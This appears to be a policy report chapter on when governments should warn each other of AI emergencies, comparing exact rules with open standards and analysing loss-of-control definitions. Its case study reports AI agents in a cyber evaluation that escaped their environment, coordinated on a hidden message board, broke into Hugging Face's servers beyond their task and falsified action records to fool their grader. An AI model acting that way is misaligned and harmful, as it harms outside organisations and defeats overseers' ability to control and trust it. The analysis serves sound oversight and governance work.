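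This example is modelled on one that Haustein, Hollmeyer and colleagues (2011) gave to national officials in *Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?* Nearly all the officials agreed that the event was serious and unusual, but fewer than 60 per cent gave the same answer on whether it carried a significant risk of international spread. If Annex 2 had required that risk for every warning, many countries might not have reported a possible new SARS.

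The procedure works less well for another scenario, a moderate rise in dengue. Officials disagreed about whether the rise was serious and whether it was likely to spread, and they split almost evenly on whether to notify. Haustein and colleagues suggest that officials would fully agree on seriousness only if there were numerical thresholds for the increase in cases.

### Do officials agree on what to report?

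The full survey ran from November 2009 to January 2010. Haustein and colleagues invited the offices that handle notifications in 193 countries to assess ten fictitious events, and 142 did so. Seven public health experts assessed the same events. An answer became the standard when at least five of the seven experts gave it.

Across the ten events, the median share of countries that gave the most common answer on notification was 78 per cent. The median was 80 per cent for the six events that most countries would have reported, but 55 per cent, close to an even split, for the other four. A typical country recognised four of the five events that the experts considered notifiable, but correctly left out only two of the four that they did not.

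Officials in 64 per cent of countries also broke the two-out-of-four rule at least once, for example by finding two criteria satisfied and then deciding not to notify. Following the rule strictly would have produced more false alarms without catching significantly more of the events that mattered. The officials' judgement seems to have compensated for how broad the questions were.

*Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases* (Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues, 2012) tested the questions on 175 past events, such as the appearance of a new pathogen or of drug resistance. One investigator applied the questions strictly, using only information available at the time. Three experts then judged with hindsight which events had been of international concern. The investigator would have reported 44 of the 46 that were, but also 80 of the 129 that were not,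 so nearly two out of three warnings would have been false alarms.

In one study, the officials disagreed most often about international spread. In the other, the single investigator matched the experts 81 per cent of the time on spread but only about half the time on seriousness. Officials can therefore disagree on a question that a careful reader could answer well, and their agreement on an answer does not show that it is right. Neither study measured what governments do when a warning could reduce their trade.

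Edelstein and colleagues argue that false alarms are acceptable while notifications are few, because a missed outbreak is much worse. WHO can also handle false alarms. In an average month, its staff pick up about 1,000 relevant signals and open files on about 35 new events, according to WHO's slides. A channel between two rival governments has no such filter, and a false alarm about an AI attack could lead the receiving government to put its forces on alert. If an AI trigger were as broad as Annex 2, states would need a way to mark a warning as tentative.

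Too few warnings have been a bigger problem than too many. Haustein and colleagues cite a WHO audit which found that the national offices were "not yet a major source of early information". They blame obstacles inside countries more than the wording of Annex 2. A survey of 133 of these offices in *Descriptive review and evaluation of the functioning of the International Health Regulations* (Anema, Druyts and colleagues, 2012) supports this view. Of the officials who answered, 89 per cent considered the 24-hour limit reasonable, but 40 per cent needed clearance from two or three people or offices before they could notify WHO. 31 per cent feared that contacting a neighbouring country early would alarm its government, and 22 per cent feared it would lead to needless trade or travel restrictions. Half wanted numerical thresholds for particular diseases.

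### What is different about AI

The nuclear convention can do without a numerical threshold partly because scientists can measure radiation. In the ruthenium case, Russian and French experts disagreed about the source, but both could state doses and concentrations in units the other side understood. National nuclear regulators do set numerical limits. Behrens and Özcan note in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* that American operators must show that the risk of core damage is below one in 10,000 per reactor per year, whereas AI developers work with loosely defined conditions. No comparable unit measures how far an AI agent has escaped control. Investigators can count the machines it has entered, but ten machines at a power company may matter more than 10,000 home computers. An AI trigger that copied the phrase "safety significance" would therefore leave more room for argument than the nuclear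 one does.

Outsiders are also less likely to notice an AI emergency. Fallout reaches foreign monitoring stations, and sick people go to hospitals, so a government that hides a nuclear accident or an outbreak risks exposure. The first signs of an AI failure may exist only in a developer's logs. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, point out that a company can detect that its model has helped someone with a weapon, or that its weights have been stolen, without seeing any harm that follows elsewhere. Following the example of the always-notify list, they propose three AI events that should go straight to international coordination without proof of harm: assistance with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; theft of weights; and loss of the developer's control.

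An always-notify list suits some of these events better than others. Smallpox works on such a list because it is extremely rare and a laboratory can confirm it. Theft of a frontier model's weights is the closest AI equivalent, since investigators can often establish that someone copied a file. "Assistance" with a weapon can mean anything from supplying a textbook fact to supplying a working protocol, and control over a model can weaken gradually. If drafters listed such terms without defining them, officials would disagree about them as they do about "serious" in Annex 2.

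Finally, some AI emergencies are caused deliberately, by people who can adapt to the trigger. The nuclear convention covers "accidents", a word that arguably leaves out sabotage. The health regulations do cover deliberate releases, but officials told Anema and colleagues that Annex 2 was less suited to bioterrorist attacks, and only 34 per cent of the offices had access to data on them. Unlike a disease, a hacking group could respond to a treaty that set a minimum number of infected machines by staying just below it. An always-notify event is harder to evade in this way because one confirmed case is enough to require a warning.

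## Should a trigger be an exact rule or an open standard?

Lawyers distinguish a rule, which fixes in advance what counts, from a standard, which leaves that judgement to whoever applies it. A duty to notify "any theft of a frontier model's weights" is close to a rule, and a duty to notify "serious incidents" is a standard. The health regulations use both. Their list of diseases that states must always notify works as a rule, and their four questions work as a standard. The right mix for an AI trigger depends mostly on how often officials will have to use it and how strongly they would prefer to stay silent.

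### What rules and standards cost

In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal economist Louis Kaplow treats the choice as a question of when to decide what the law requires. Lawmakers who write a rule decide this beforehand. If they write a standard, the people it binds have to estimate what it requires, and a court or regulator decides after they have acted. Rules therefore usually take more work to write, and standards take more work to apply. A law is written once but applied in every case, so rules save work overall when the same kind of situation keeps recurring.

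Suppose negotiators need 1,000 hours to agree on an exact trigger and 50 to agree on a vague one. Officials need one hour to apply the exact trigger to an event and 20 to apply the vague one. The exact trigger takes 950 more hours to negotiate and saves 19 hours per event, so it saves time overall only if there are more than 50 events.

European finance easily passes that point. Its firms reported 3,383 major computer incidents in 2025, according to the European Supervisory Authorities' *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026). International AI emergencies are much rarer, and a model that escapes from a test has little in common with a poisoning planned with a chatbot's help. Both facts favour a standard. But officials will use the trigger far more often than emergencies occur, because they must apply it to every alarming report, including false alarms. They must also decide within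 hours. The example above counts an hour of negotiation and an hour of assessment as equal, but an AI agent can spread during the assessment.

Kaplow's analysis also assumes that someone will later decide what the standard means. No court is likely to rule on whether the United States or China should have given a warning. The government that owes the warning would decide for itself what "serious" means, often when it has reasons to say nothing. This is the best argument for rules. An official who can point to an entry on an agreed list needs fewer approvals to send an embarrassing warning, and the other side can check afterwards whether the government kept its word.

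Some reluctant governments will misstate the facts to avoid an exact rule, for example by insisting that investigators are still checking whether anyone copied the weights. A defender of standards could raise this as an objection. But making a false statement of fact is riskier than interpreting a vague adjective in one's own favor, because evidence may later expose the false statement.

### Missed emergencies and needless warnings

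A government can fail to warn of a real emergency, or it can warn of something that turns out to be nothing. Suppose a timely warning of a real emergency avoids harm B, while a needless warning costs C in wasted precautions, exposed secrets and alarm. If the event is real with probability p, a warning gains pB on average and loses (1 − p)C. The government should therefore warn when

p > C / (B + C)

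Doctors use the same reasoning to decide whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, credit the medical version to Pauker and Kassirer, who wrote the threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), where H is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't have the disease. The two expressions are equivalent.

If B is 100 and C is 1, the threshold is 1/101, or about 1 per cent. The government should then send a warning even if it is almost 99 per cent sure that the warning is needless, so a trigger that covered only "confirmed" incidents would be much too strict.

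The government that has to send the warning may use different figures, because it would bear the embarrassment and the loss of secrets itself, while much of the harm from the emergency would fall on other countries. Suppose all of that harm would fall abroad and the government values foreign losses at one-twentieth of their real size, so that B is 5. If it also puts the damage to itself from warning at 5 instead of 1, its threshold becomes 5/(5 + 5), or 50 per cent, and it will wait until the emergency is as likely as not. An open standard would allow it to use this threshold.

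The formula also assumes that no better information will arrive soon. If a developer can find out within twenty minutes whether an agent has left its test machine, the government should usually wait for the answer before warning other states.

Djulbegovic and colleagues point out that the formula counts an outcome twice if doctors define a disease by the very outcome that treatment should prevent. An AI treaty would have the same problem if it defined an emergency by the harm it causes. Once investigators have confirmed a theft of weights, for instance, the event is certain but the harm that might follow is not. For such cases, Djulbegovic and colleagues recommend treatment when the risk of the bad outcome exceeds the harm of treatment divided by the share of the risk that treatment removes. If the possible harm is 100, and a warning does harm of 1 and would prevent half of the possible harm,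 the government should warn once the risk passes 2 per cent.

### What repeated false alarms change

With a threshold of 1 per cent, a government could send dozens of false alarms for every real emergency, and the recipient might stop listening. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) models this possibility for weather warnings. In the model, the share of people who comply depends on the false-alarm rate, so a forecaster has to consider how today's warning will affect the response to later ones.

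The same adjustment works for the AI example. Suppose each false alarm makes the recipient 5 percentage points less likely to act on the next real emergency. That puts 5 of the 100 units of avoidable harm at risk, so the total harm from a needless warning is 6 units and the threshold rises to 6/106, or just under 6 per cent. If the recipient is already so sceptical that it acts on only half of all warnings, B falls to 50 and the threshold rises to about 11 per cent, which is still far below "more likely than not".

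Researchers disagree about how real warning fatigue is. *Crying Wolf*, from the Australian research centre Bushfire CRC, describes it as conventional wisdom that people take for granted, and *Socio-meteorology* (2021) calls its existence "still debatable". Mackie (2023), in *False Alarms and Near Misses*, reports that people usually respond just as well to the next warning if they understand why a false alarm happened. Over time, though, people become less likely to act early on warnings about hazards with many false alarms.

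These findings concern the public. A foreign ministry is easier to brief than a town, but a rival's ministry may suspect that a false alarm was a test of its reactions. Requiring states to explain each of their false alarms within a few days would take little effort and would probably make it easier to keep a low threshold for warnings.

### How vague triggers fail

Officials who apply a vague trigger honestly can still disagree, as the survey on Annex 2 found. Gomez and colleagues show that a vague phrase can also need a lot of further definition before anyone can use it. One of the EU's criteria is a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights. For a developer to apply this criterion, someone would first have to list all those duties, decide what would breach each one, and work out which signs of a breach would appear in the developer's data. Even "serious harm to a person's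 health" is hard to apply, because developers have no agreed way to measure how serious a harm is.

Gomez and colleagues observe that developers see most AI hazards first but have the least incentive to report them. A vague trigger therefore gives the most discretion to those with the strongest reasons not to report. It is still unclear, for example, whether OpenAI owed the EU a report about the RubyGems episode.

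The best argument for a standard is that it can cover an emergency that no drafter imagined. Few people writing a list in 2023 would have thought of test agents that use a stranger's website as a message board. States could also clarify the standard over time. At the regular meetings that Godek and Elmgren propose, American and Chinese officials could discuss past events and record which ones should have led to a warning. After some years, these examples would give the standard much of the clarity of a rule. But if the first real emergency came before the officials had discussed any cases, they would have no examples to guide them.

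### How exact triggers fail

An exact threshold excludes harmful events that fall just below it. Gomez and colleagues give the example of a breach that affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm, but falls short of California's thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion. A numerical threshold can also be useless in the first hours. Three hours into an attack on hospitals, nobody knows how many patients will die, so officials can't use a trigger based on deaths to decide whether to warn other states. A rule works quickly only if it depends on facts that somebody can establish early, such as whether an agent is running on a machine abroad.

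The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* summarises a discussion at the 2025 AI Action Summit in Paris about numerical limits on acceptable risk. American aviation regulators, for instance, require that failures that would prevent a safe landing have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. Participants doubted that anyone could set such figures for frontier AI, because the systems keep changing, have many uses and have caused few recorded incidents. Others objected that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it. This is a fair argument for starting early, although radiation is much easier to measure than the danger from an AI system.

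The OECD's summary also lists "gameability" as an open question. If the trigger is 1,000 infected machines, a developer can avoid it by reporting two outbreaks of 600 as separate incidents. Numerical thresholds also become outdated. Governments have used training computation as a rough sign of danger, with a threshold of 10²⁵ operations in the EU's AI Act and 10²⁶ in a US executive order. As developers learn to get the same abilities from less computation, a dangerous model can fall below either figure.

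Some of these failures come from narrow rules, but an exact rule can also be broad. Kaplow treats how detailed a law is as a separate question from whether lawmakers fix its content in advance. For example, "Notify whenever an AI agent runs without permission on machines in another country" is exact, short and broad. It would produce some needless warnings about harmless agents, but a needless warning usually does less harm than a missed one, so it is better to make the rule slightly too broad than slightly too narrow.

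### A list with a general clause

The obvious compromise is a list of events that states must always report and officials can recognise quickly, followed by a general clause for any other event of similar gravity, including those nobody foresaw. Listing an event makes it hard for a state to justify staying silent about it.

Officials may treat the list as complete. A government that wants to stay silent about a strange event could argue that the drafters would have listed it if they had wanted a warning. The agreement should therefore state that the list is only a minimum. The general clause also needs a more definite test than "serious". The test could be, for example, whether another state could protect itself or help contain the event if it learned of it today. Officials would still have to use judgement, but they would be judging how useful the warning would be to others, and they would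 be less likely to confuse that with how embarrassing it would be to themselves.

### Several measurable criteria

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers banks, insurers and other financial firms, combines several numbers so that no single one decides. The thresholds are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024). An incident can be "major" only if it affects critical services, such as the computer systems behind a firm's most important functions. It must also either involve a malicious break-in that may lead to loss of data, or meet at least two of the following conditions, slightly simplified here:

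- it affects more than 10 per cent of a service's clients, more than 100,000 clients, or more than 10 per cent of normal daily transactions
- it lasts more than 24 hours, or interrupts a critical service for more than two
- it has an impact in at least two member states
- it compromises data in a way that harms the firm's business or its ability to meet regulatory requirements
- it costs the firm more than €100,000, or probably will
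- it damages the firm's reputation, for which press coverage is enough

DORA also makes it harder to split an incident into smaller ones. Most firms must add together incidents that share an apparent root cause and occur at least twice within six months, and report them as one if together they meet the test. The requirement about critical services would be just as useful for AI, because it makes the kind of machine affected the first test and the numerical threshold the second.

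Firms must send a first notice within four hours of classifying an incident as major and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. They must then send a fuller report within 72 hours and a final one within a further month. Because the 24-hour limit starts when the firm becomes aware of the incident, delaying the classification gains it little time.

Reporting practices still differed across sectors and countries in the first year despite the numerical criteria, which the European Supervisory Authorities attribute to the system being new. One company used its own interpretation of the criteria for long enough to inflate the total for its part of the industry. The thresholds are also low. Almost 60 per cent of the major incidents affected fewer than 1,000 clients or none, while 1,056 incidents, nearly three a day, had effects in another country. That would be too many for a hotline between rival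 governments, though supervisors can handle it. An AI agreement could copy DORA's structure but would need much higher thresholds.

The trigger would also need fewer criteria. *A Model of the Optimal Complexity of Legal Rules* (Kaplow, 1995) describes how complex rules separate harmful from harmless conduct more accurately but take more effort to understand, and some people choose not to learn them. A bank's compliance department can work through six conditions, but a duty officer called at night may have only the developer's first report. Three questions might be enough: whether the system is still active, whether it has reached another country and whether it has entered critical infrastructure. A state would have to warn others if the answer to any two was yes.

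### Informal alerts and formal notifications

States could also use two kinds of warning with different thresholds. A technical official might send an informal alert that commits the government to nothing, while a formal notification would go to ministers and ask for action. Suppose an informal alert prevents only 20 units of harm in a real emergency, because the recipient takes minor precautions, and causes 0.1 units if it is needless. It is worth sending if the probability of a real emergency is at least about 0.5 per cent. If a formal notification prevents 100 units and causes 5, upgrading the alert prevents another 80 in a real emergency and causes another 4.9 if it is needless, so officials should upgrade at about 6 per cent.

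The sender should also state roughly how likely the emergency is. Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Credible Forecast Guidance in a Cost-Loss Game*, cite earlier studies in which people made better decisions when given a measure of the risk than when given only a best guess, though their decisions were still not optimal. An official who is told the chance is perhaps one in fifty can check the logs without putting anyone on alert.

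DORA has a similar lower tier. Firms may voluntarily report significant cyber threats that have not yet caused an incident, if the threats are likely to materialise and could do enough damage.

The main objection to two tiers is that a government could send a vague informal alert and later claim that it had given warning. A time limit would help. For example, the sender could have 24 hours to upgrade the alert, withdraw it or explain why it is still unsure. A nervous recipient might also treat an informal alert as a formal one, which is a reason for states to agree in advance on how to label alerts.

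### Triggers that officials can amend

Drafters can help keep a trigger up to date by putting its numbers and examples in an annex that is easier to change than the main text. In DORA, the EU's legislators named the criteria and left the Commission to set the thresholds, so they don't have to reopen the law whenever a figure proves wrong. But the Commission adopted the thresholds fifteen months after legislators passed the law, and frontier models can change a great deal in that time.

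States therefore need a trigger they can use from the first day. *AI risk thresholds*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), proposes that governments begin with interim thresholds in words, turn them into numbers where possible and revise them regularly. It argues that reasonable but imperfect thresholds protect the public better than waiting for certainty, and notes that radiology and food safety have relied on expert consensus where data were scarce. The proposal covers dangerous abilities in models, but the same sequence would work for incidents. A general clause could apply at once, and officials could add numbers as they learned from real cases.

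Sovereign states will be less willing than EU members to let an outside body set their obligations. The United States and China could instead let officials amend an annex by exchanging letters, which requires both to agree but avoids a new treaty. A wider agreement could put changes into effect for every member that does not object within, say, 60 days. Legislators may object that this lets officials extend a duty without parliament's approval. Keeping the types of event in the main text, and only the numbers and examples in the annex, would answer much of that concern. A government might also try to weaken the trigger after an embarrassing incident, so the old figures should stay in force until the parties agree on new ones.

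## When does loss of control over an AI system call for a warning?

Gomez and colleagues would put loss of control on a list of events that always trigger international coordination, but the term has no agreed meaning. Governments would send warnings constantly under one published definition and usually too late under another.

### What each definition would trigger

The 2026 International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment by a large group of experts, has the narrowest of the well-known definitions of loss of control. It requires that general-purpose AI systems be operating outside anyone's control and that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible" (quoted in Gruetzemacher, 2026). Gruetzemacher's *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* adopts this definition to limit its emergency plans to catastrophes, and a strict test suits that purpose because the plans for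 the worst ones include shutting down power supplies. The definition is much too strict for deciding whether to warn another government. A government usually finds out how hard it is to regain control by trying and failing, and by then an agent that began on one company's machines may be running in several countries.

The broadest definition is in a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It covers any AI system that "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming", which includes a chatbot that writes 600 words when asked for 500. The last item in the definition is unpredictable behaviour that is harmful to humanity, but the harm condition seems to apply only to that item. The breadth does little damage in the bill itself, which would use the definition to tell the Department of Energy which risks to study.

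*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), published by the American research institute RAND, takes a middle position. It describes situations where human oversight "fails to adequately constrain" an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. Officials could apply this definition on the first day, because they wouldn't have to determine whether anyone can regain control. But "adequately" and "potentially catastrophic" are vague enough that a reluctant government could easily justify staying silent.

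The EU's Code of Practice is looser still, defining loss of control as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) point out that a model cheating on a test arguably meets this definition already. So does a coding agent that wiped a company's production database after its user told it to change nothing.

### Deviation, bounded loss and strict loss

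Stix and colleagues, who work at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, propose degrees of loss of control instead of a single definition. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of loss of control, of which 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic cost. They then placed the 12 on two axes. Severity is how many people an event affects, and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which means both stopping the AI system from doing more and stopping whatever it has already set off. If a system had released a virus, for example, switching it off would not end the epidemic. The three degrees are:

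- **Deviation:** some harm or inconvenience, and fairly easy to contain
- **Bounded loss of control:** great damage or suffering, and difficult but possible to contain, perhaps at great cost
- **Strict loss of control:** as severe and permanent as an event can be, such as human extinction

Stix and colleagues draw the line between deviation and bounded loss at $1 billion in economic losses, or about $1.4 billion after inflation. They took the figure from a 2011 US government assessment of which hazards count as national-level events. That assessment used a $1 billion threshold for cyberattacks on data but only $100 million for earthquakes, floods and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure. Because Stix and colleagues chose the higher figure, an AI system that did $500 million of damage to a power grid would be a national-level event under the original assessment but only a deviation under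 theirs.

They measure both axes on a logarithmic scale from 0 to 100, where 100 stands for $550 trillion:

score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

On this scale, $1.4 billion scores 62. Stix and colleagues use the same cost estimate for severity and persistence, so every scenario gets the same score on both axes. The cheapest of the 12 scenarios would cost $30 billion, about 20 times the threshold, so none of them shows what an event near the threshold would look like. They acknowledge that the boundaries are not exact and that cost may not be the perfect measure.

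A duty to warn requires measuring persistence and severity separately. An agent that has copied itself to servers in six countries and done nothing else is very persistent but has cost almost nothing. Measured by cost, it counts as a deviation, yet the six governments would want to know at once. An agent that destroys $2 billion of one company's data before its operator switches it off is far above the cost threshold, but other states could do little with the news. A trigger should therefore depend more on persistence than on severity. Persistence is also easier to judge early, since a developer knows whether it has stopped an agent long before anyone can add up the damage.

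### Signs that come before a loss of control

The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank in the United States, borrows a method that intelligence agencies use to anticipate attacks. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, list seven indicators:

- scheming, or covertly pursuing the wrong goals while appearing to comply
- manipulation of vulnerable users or of the system's own operators
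- deception
- self-preserving behaviour, such as avoiding shutdown or correction
- unauthorised acquisition of resources, such as access rights
- goal misgeneralisation, in which a system competently pursues a goal that worked in training but is wrong in a new situation
- drift, a gradual loss of safe behaviour while the system is in use

All seven indicators have already appeared in experiments, academic research or commercial products, so a single indicator cannot be enough for an international warning. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues combine them into warning levels from 0 to 5. Level 1 means the indicators have appeared only in research or controlled tests. Levels 2 and 3 cover isolated and then repeated incidents in deployed systems. Level 4 involves widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm. At level 5, controls have failed and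 corrective measures do not work. The levels describe how worried governments should be about AI in general and are less suited to judging a single event as it happens.

Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. To improve detection, they advise governments and developers to agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for recognising it, standardise tests for dangerous behaviour, and track computing resources. For escalation, they want developers to write down who must tell whom and to rehearse the procedure. They also want governments to consider mandatory reporting, protect whistleblowers and coordinate across borders. A year after they published this advice, OpenAI's staff had no agreed threshold to use when deciding what to do about escaping agents.

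### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks, to measure how well its models could break into software. It ran the models as agents on isolated virtual computers and switched off some safeguards to reveal their full abilities. Most of the agents behind the incident ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not intend to release. Others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI was already selling a version of that model.

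The escape had begun two months earlier. On 12 May an agent in a training run needed a missing file and left a note for other agents on an internal service that supplied them all with software. Other agents found such notes and added their own, which turned the service into a message board. By 26 May agents had also used the service to reach the internet. One OpenAI team noticed at about that time, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in July did not know about the board or what it meant, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

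OpenAI missed or failed to act on further warnings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 27 June an alert led security staff to agents that were using the service to communicate and to reach other parts of the network. According to OpenAI's technical report, the staff on call advised that the evaluation did not have to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the service. OpenAI took it offline the next day and found that someone or something had gained administrator control of it. The company fixed the flaws it knew about and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July.

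On 8 July the agents found new ways to reach the internet and leave messages. The evaluator METR and the research group Redwood Research later sent three people to OpenAI for six days to study what followed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents on the new message board and more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

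The agents got in by using login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online and by exploiting flaws in the company's systems. On 11 July they began running commands on its servers. In under 13 hours they went from having access to one server to having administrator-level access in several parts of the network. They ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face counted more than 17,600 hacking actions, according to Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack*. The company shut the agents out on 13 July.

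The agents were trying to pass their test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, 93 per cent were among those 198. Some of the 198 were impossible because of mistakes in the test. The agents quickly worked out how to produce the expected answers, but they believed that an automated grader would also check how they had obtained them. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked, not to steal answers. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions online, though it agrees that concern about the grader kept the agents going. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how agents obtained their answers, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

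Nobody had told the agents to attack an outside company, and they recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. Of 533 agents active on the board when the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined in. Agents also developed ways to falsify the record of their actions, and METR found falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined. These entries were small trials, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the grader rather than people.

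Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI noticed a problem on 19 July, after an alert about unusual activity on its own network. Agents gained administrator control of a research cluster there the same day. On 20 July OpenAI connected the two events, told Hugging Face and began to contain the agents. It told the public on 21 July, about ten days after the main intrusion. By 23 July it had shut down almost all work with the model's family, but it found one more version still running and stopped it on 29 July.

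METR's investigation mostly covers 7 to 13 July, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from it. Everything about May, June and the late discovery comes from OpenAI's own account. That account is fairly credible because it is unflattering to the company, but nobody outside OpenAI has publicly confirmed it.

### Which governments were told?

The US government knew by 23 July at the latest, when a White House official said that Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, had been briefed, according to Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026). A news report republished by Ted Lieu's office says the briefing was about OpenAI's disclosure, which suggests that Kratsios was briefed after Hugging Face had dealt with the attack.

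OpenAI also disclosed the July events to the EU's AI Office, though the date is unclear. According to *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026), the Commission confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had filed a further report, about the German-language website its agents had used as a message board. The Commission would not say when it received the report or which article of the AI Act OpenAI had filed it under.

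California received no mandatory report. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" of SB 53, Mission Local reported. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, had reached the same view more tentatively in July. They noted that New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in identical words, and that only the deception trigger could apply because nobody had been hurt. At the time, the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they did. METR published its evidence of falsified records on 26 August, which strengthens the case that they did. The developer would still have to accept that the event showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which Arnold and Llerena consider the hardest condition to meet.

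No government appears to have said publicly that it warned another. A warning would have been most useful between 9 and 13 July, but Hugging Face did not yet know who was behind the attack, and OpenAI had not yet learned what its own logs contained. If OpenAI had told a government in May that its agents were reaching the internet, officials might have asked OpenAI about the attack as soon as they heard of it.

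### Four thresholds applied to the case

A threshold can be met long before anyone knows it. The table shows both dates for four candidates.

| Candidate threshold | When the agents met it | When OpenAI staff knew |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the authorised environment | 26 May | Late May, but only one team |
| Harm to outsiders | 9 July, when an agent took over an outside organisation's application | 20 July or later |
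| Spread to other systems | 26 June inside OpenAI; by 11 July across several outside organisations | 5 July for the spread inside OpenAI; 20 July for Hugging Face |
| Still not stopped 24 hours after discovery | Late May | Late May |

A warning triggered by an AI system **leaving the authorised environment** would have come earliest, 46 days before the agents ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. But such escapes are common. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar ones within days of OpenAI's disclosure, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The Decoder reported that METR had already documented dozens more incidents of agents misbehaving at all the major AI companies. Company reports to their own governments, or informal alerts, would suit events this frequent better than formal notifications.

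**Harm to outsiders** is the easiest threshold to defend politically, but in this case it would not have triggered a warning until a week after the attack ended. It also needs a minimum level of harm. As early as 13 May, an agent had used a stranger's exposed login to look for a file on Hugging Face, which was a kind of trespass but too minor to be an international emergency.

**Spread to other systems** shows that the danger is growing. OpenAI knew by 5 July that the shared service had been taken over, so a duty to warn at that stage would have applied before any outside organisation suffered serious harm. Drafters should distinguish between agents that reach other machines and agents that copy themselves onto those machines. In July the agents sent commands to Hugging Face's servers while their models ran at OpenAI, so OpenAI could end the attack by ending the evaluation. If the models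 had copied themselves to servers abroad, OpenAI would have needed help from other governments.

**Failure to stop the system within a set time** comes closest to the ordinary meaning of losing control. The idea already has some support in Congress, where Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed a "kill switch" bill in the days after OpenAI's disclosure. The trigger should apply if the agents are still active at the deadline, whatever the reason. If it required a failed attempt to stop them, it would not have applied on 27 June, when the staff on call did not try. "Stopped" also needs a definition. OpenAI began halting the evaluations within about a day of the alert on 19 July, but took ten days to find the last running version of the model. The agents were also out again within three days of the repairs of 5 July, so a developer should have to show that it has closed the route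 they used.

A combination works better than any of the four alone. States could send an informal alert when agents have left their authorised environment and the developer cannot confirm within 24 hours that it has stopped them and closed the route they used. They could send a formal notification when such agents have also taken control of someone else's systems. For the 2026 case, this would have meant an informal alert in late May and a formal notification by 20 July, or sooner if the May alert had prompted someone to investigate. States would not need to send either for an escape that the company ends within a day and that harms no one.

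### Should events in testing count?

There is a reasonable argument for exempting tests from the duty to warn. Developers deliberately provoke bad behaviour in tests, and they switch off safeguards to do it. OpenAI argues that the protections on its commercial products would have caught the July attack, so the attack is weaker evidence about those products than it first appears. A duty to report whatever happens in a test could also discourage testing. Arnold and Llerena warn that companies will skip risk assessments, or do them badly, if the assessments create the duty to report. Warning about an unreleased model also has a diplomatic drawback, because it would give a rival government information about what the model can do.

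The argument for including tests is stronger, at least for events that reach the outside world. The agents that broke into Hugging Face's servers were being tested, and that did not make the servers any safer. Developers also use their most capable models internally before release, often with fewer safeguards, so a trigger limited to deployed products would omit the models most likely to get out of control. The EU's research exemption makes it unclear whether tests are covered, and an international agreement should not copy it.

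A serious event can be rated too low on the Institute for Security and Technology's warning levels if its setting decides the rating. The July agents were in a controlled evaluation, which suggests level 1. But they gained unauthorized access, falsified records, arguably schemed against their grader and did measurable harm to another company, all of which belongs at level 4.

SB 53's deception trigger depends on the purpose of the test. This would be risky in an international trigger, because a developer could avoid giving a warning by saying that a hacking test is designed to elicit hacking. It would be better for the trigger to depend on where the effects occur. If an agent deceives its grader or attacks a dummy target inside the test environment, the developer should record it and perhaps include it in a periodic report to its own government, as Arnold and Llerena suggest for less urgent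 events. Once the agent reaches a machine outside that environment, the ordinary thresholds should apply as if the model were already on sale. The warning could still leave out most of the developer's secrets, because other governments need to know what the agent is doing and how to block it, but seldom how well the model scored.

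## Should the theft of model weights be notified?

A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, and nothing stops working. Any harm comes later, perhaps in another country and caused by people the developer has never heard of. The developer can't see what the thief does with the copy, and the victims of a later attack may never learn which model the attackers used. Nobody can recall the copy, because the thief can make more and hide them on other servers.

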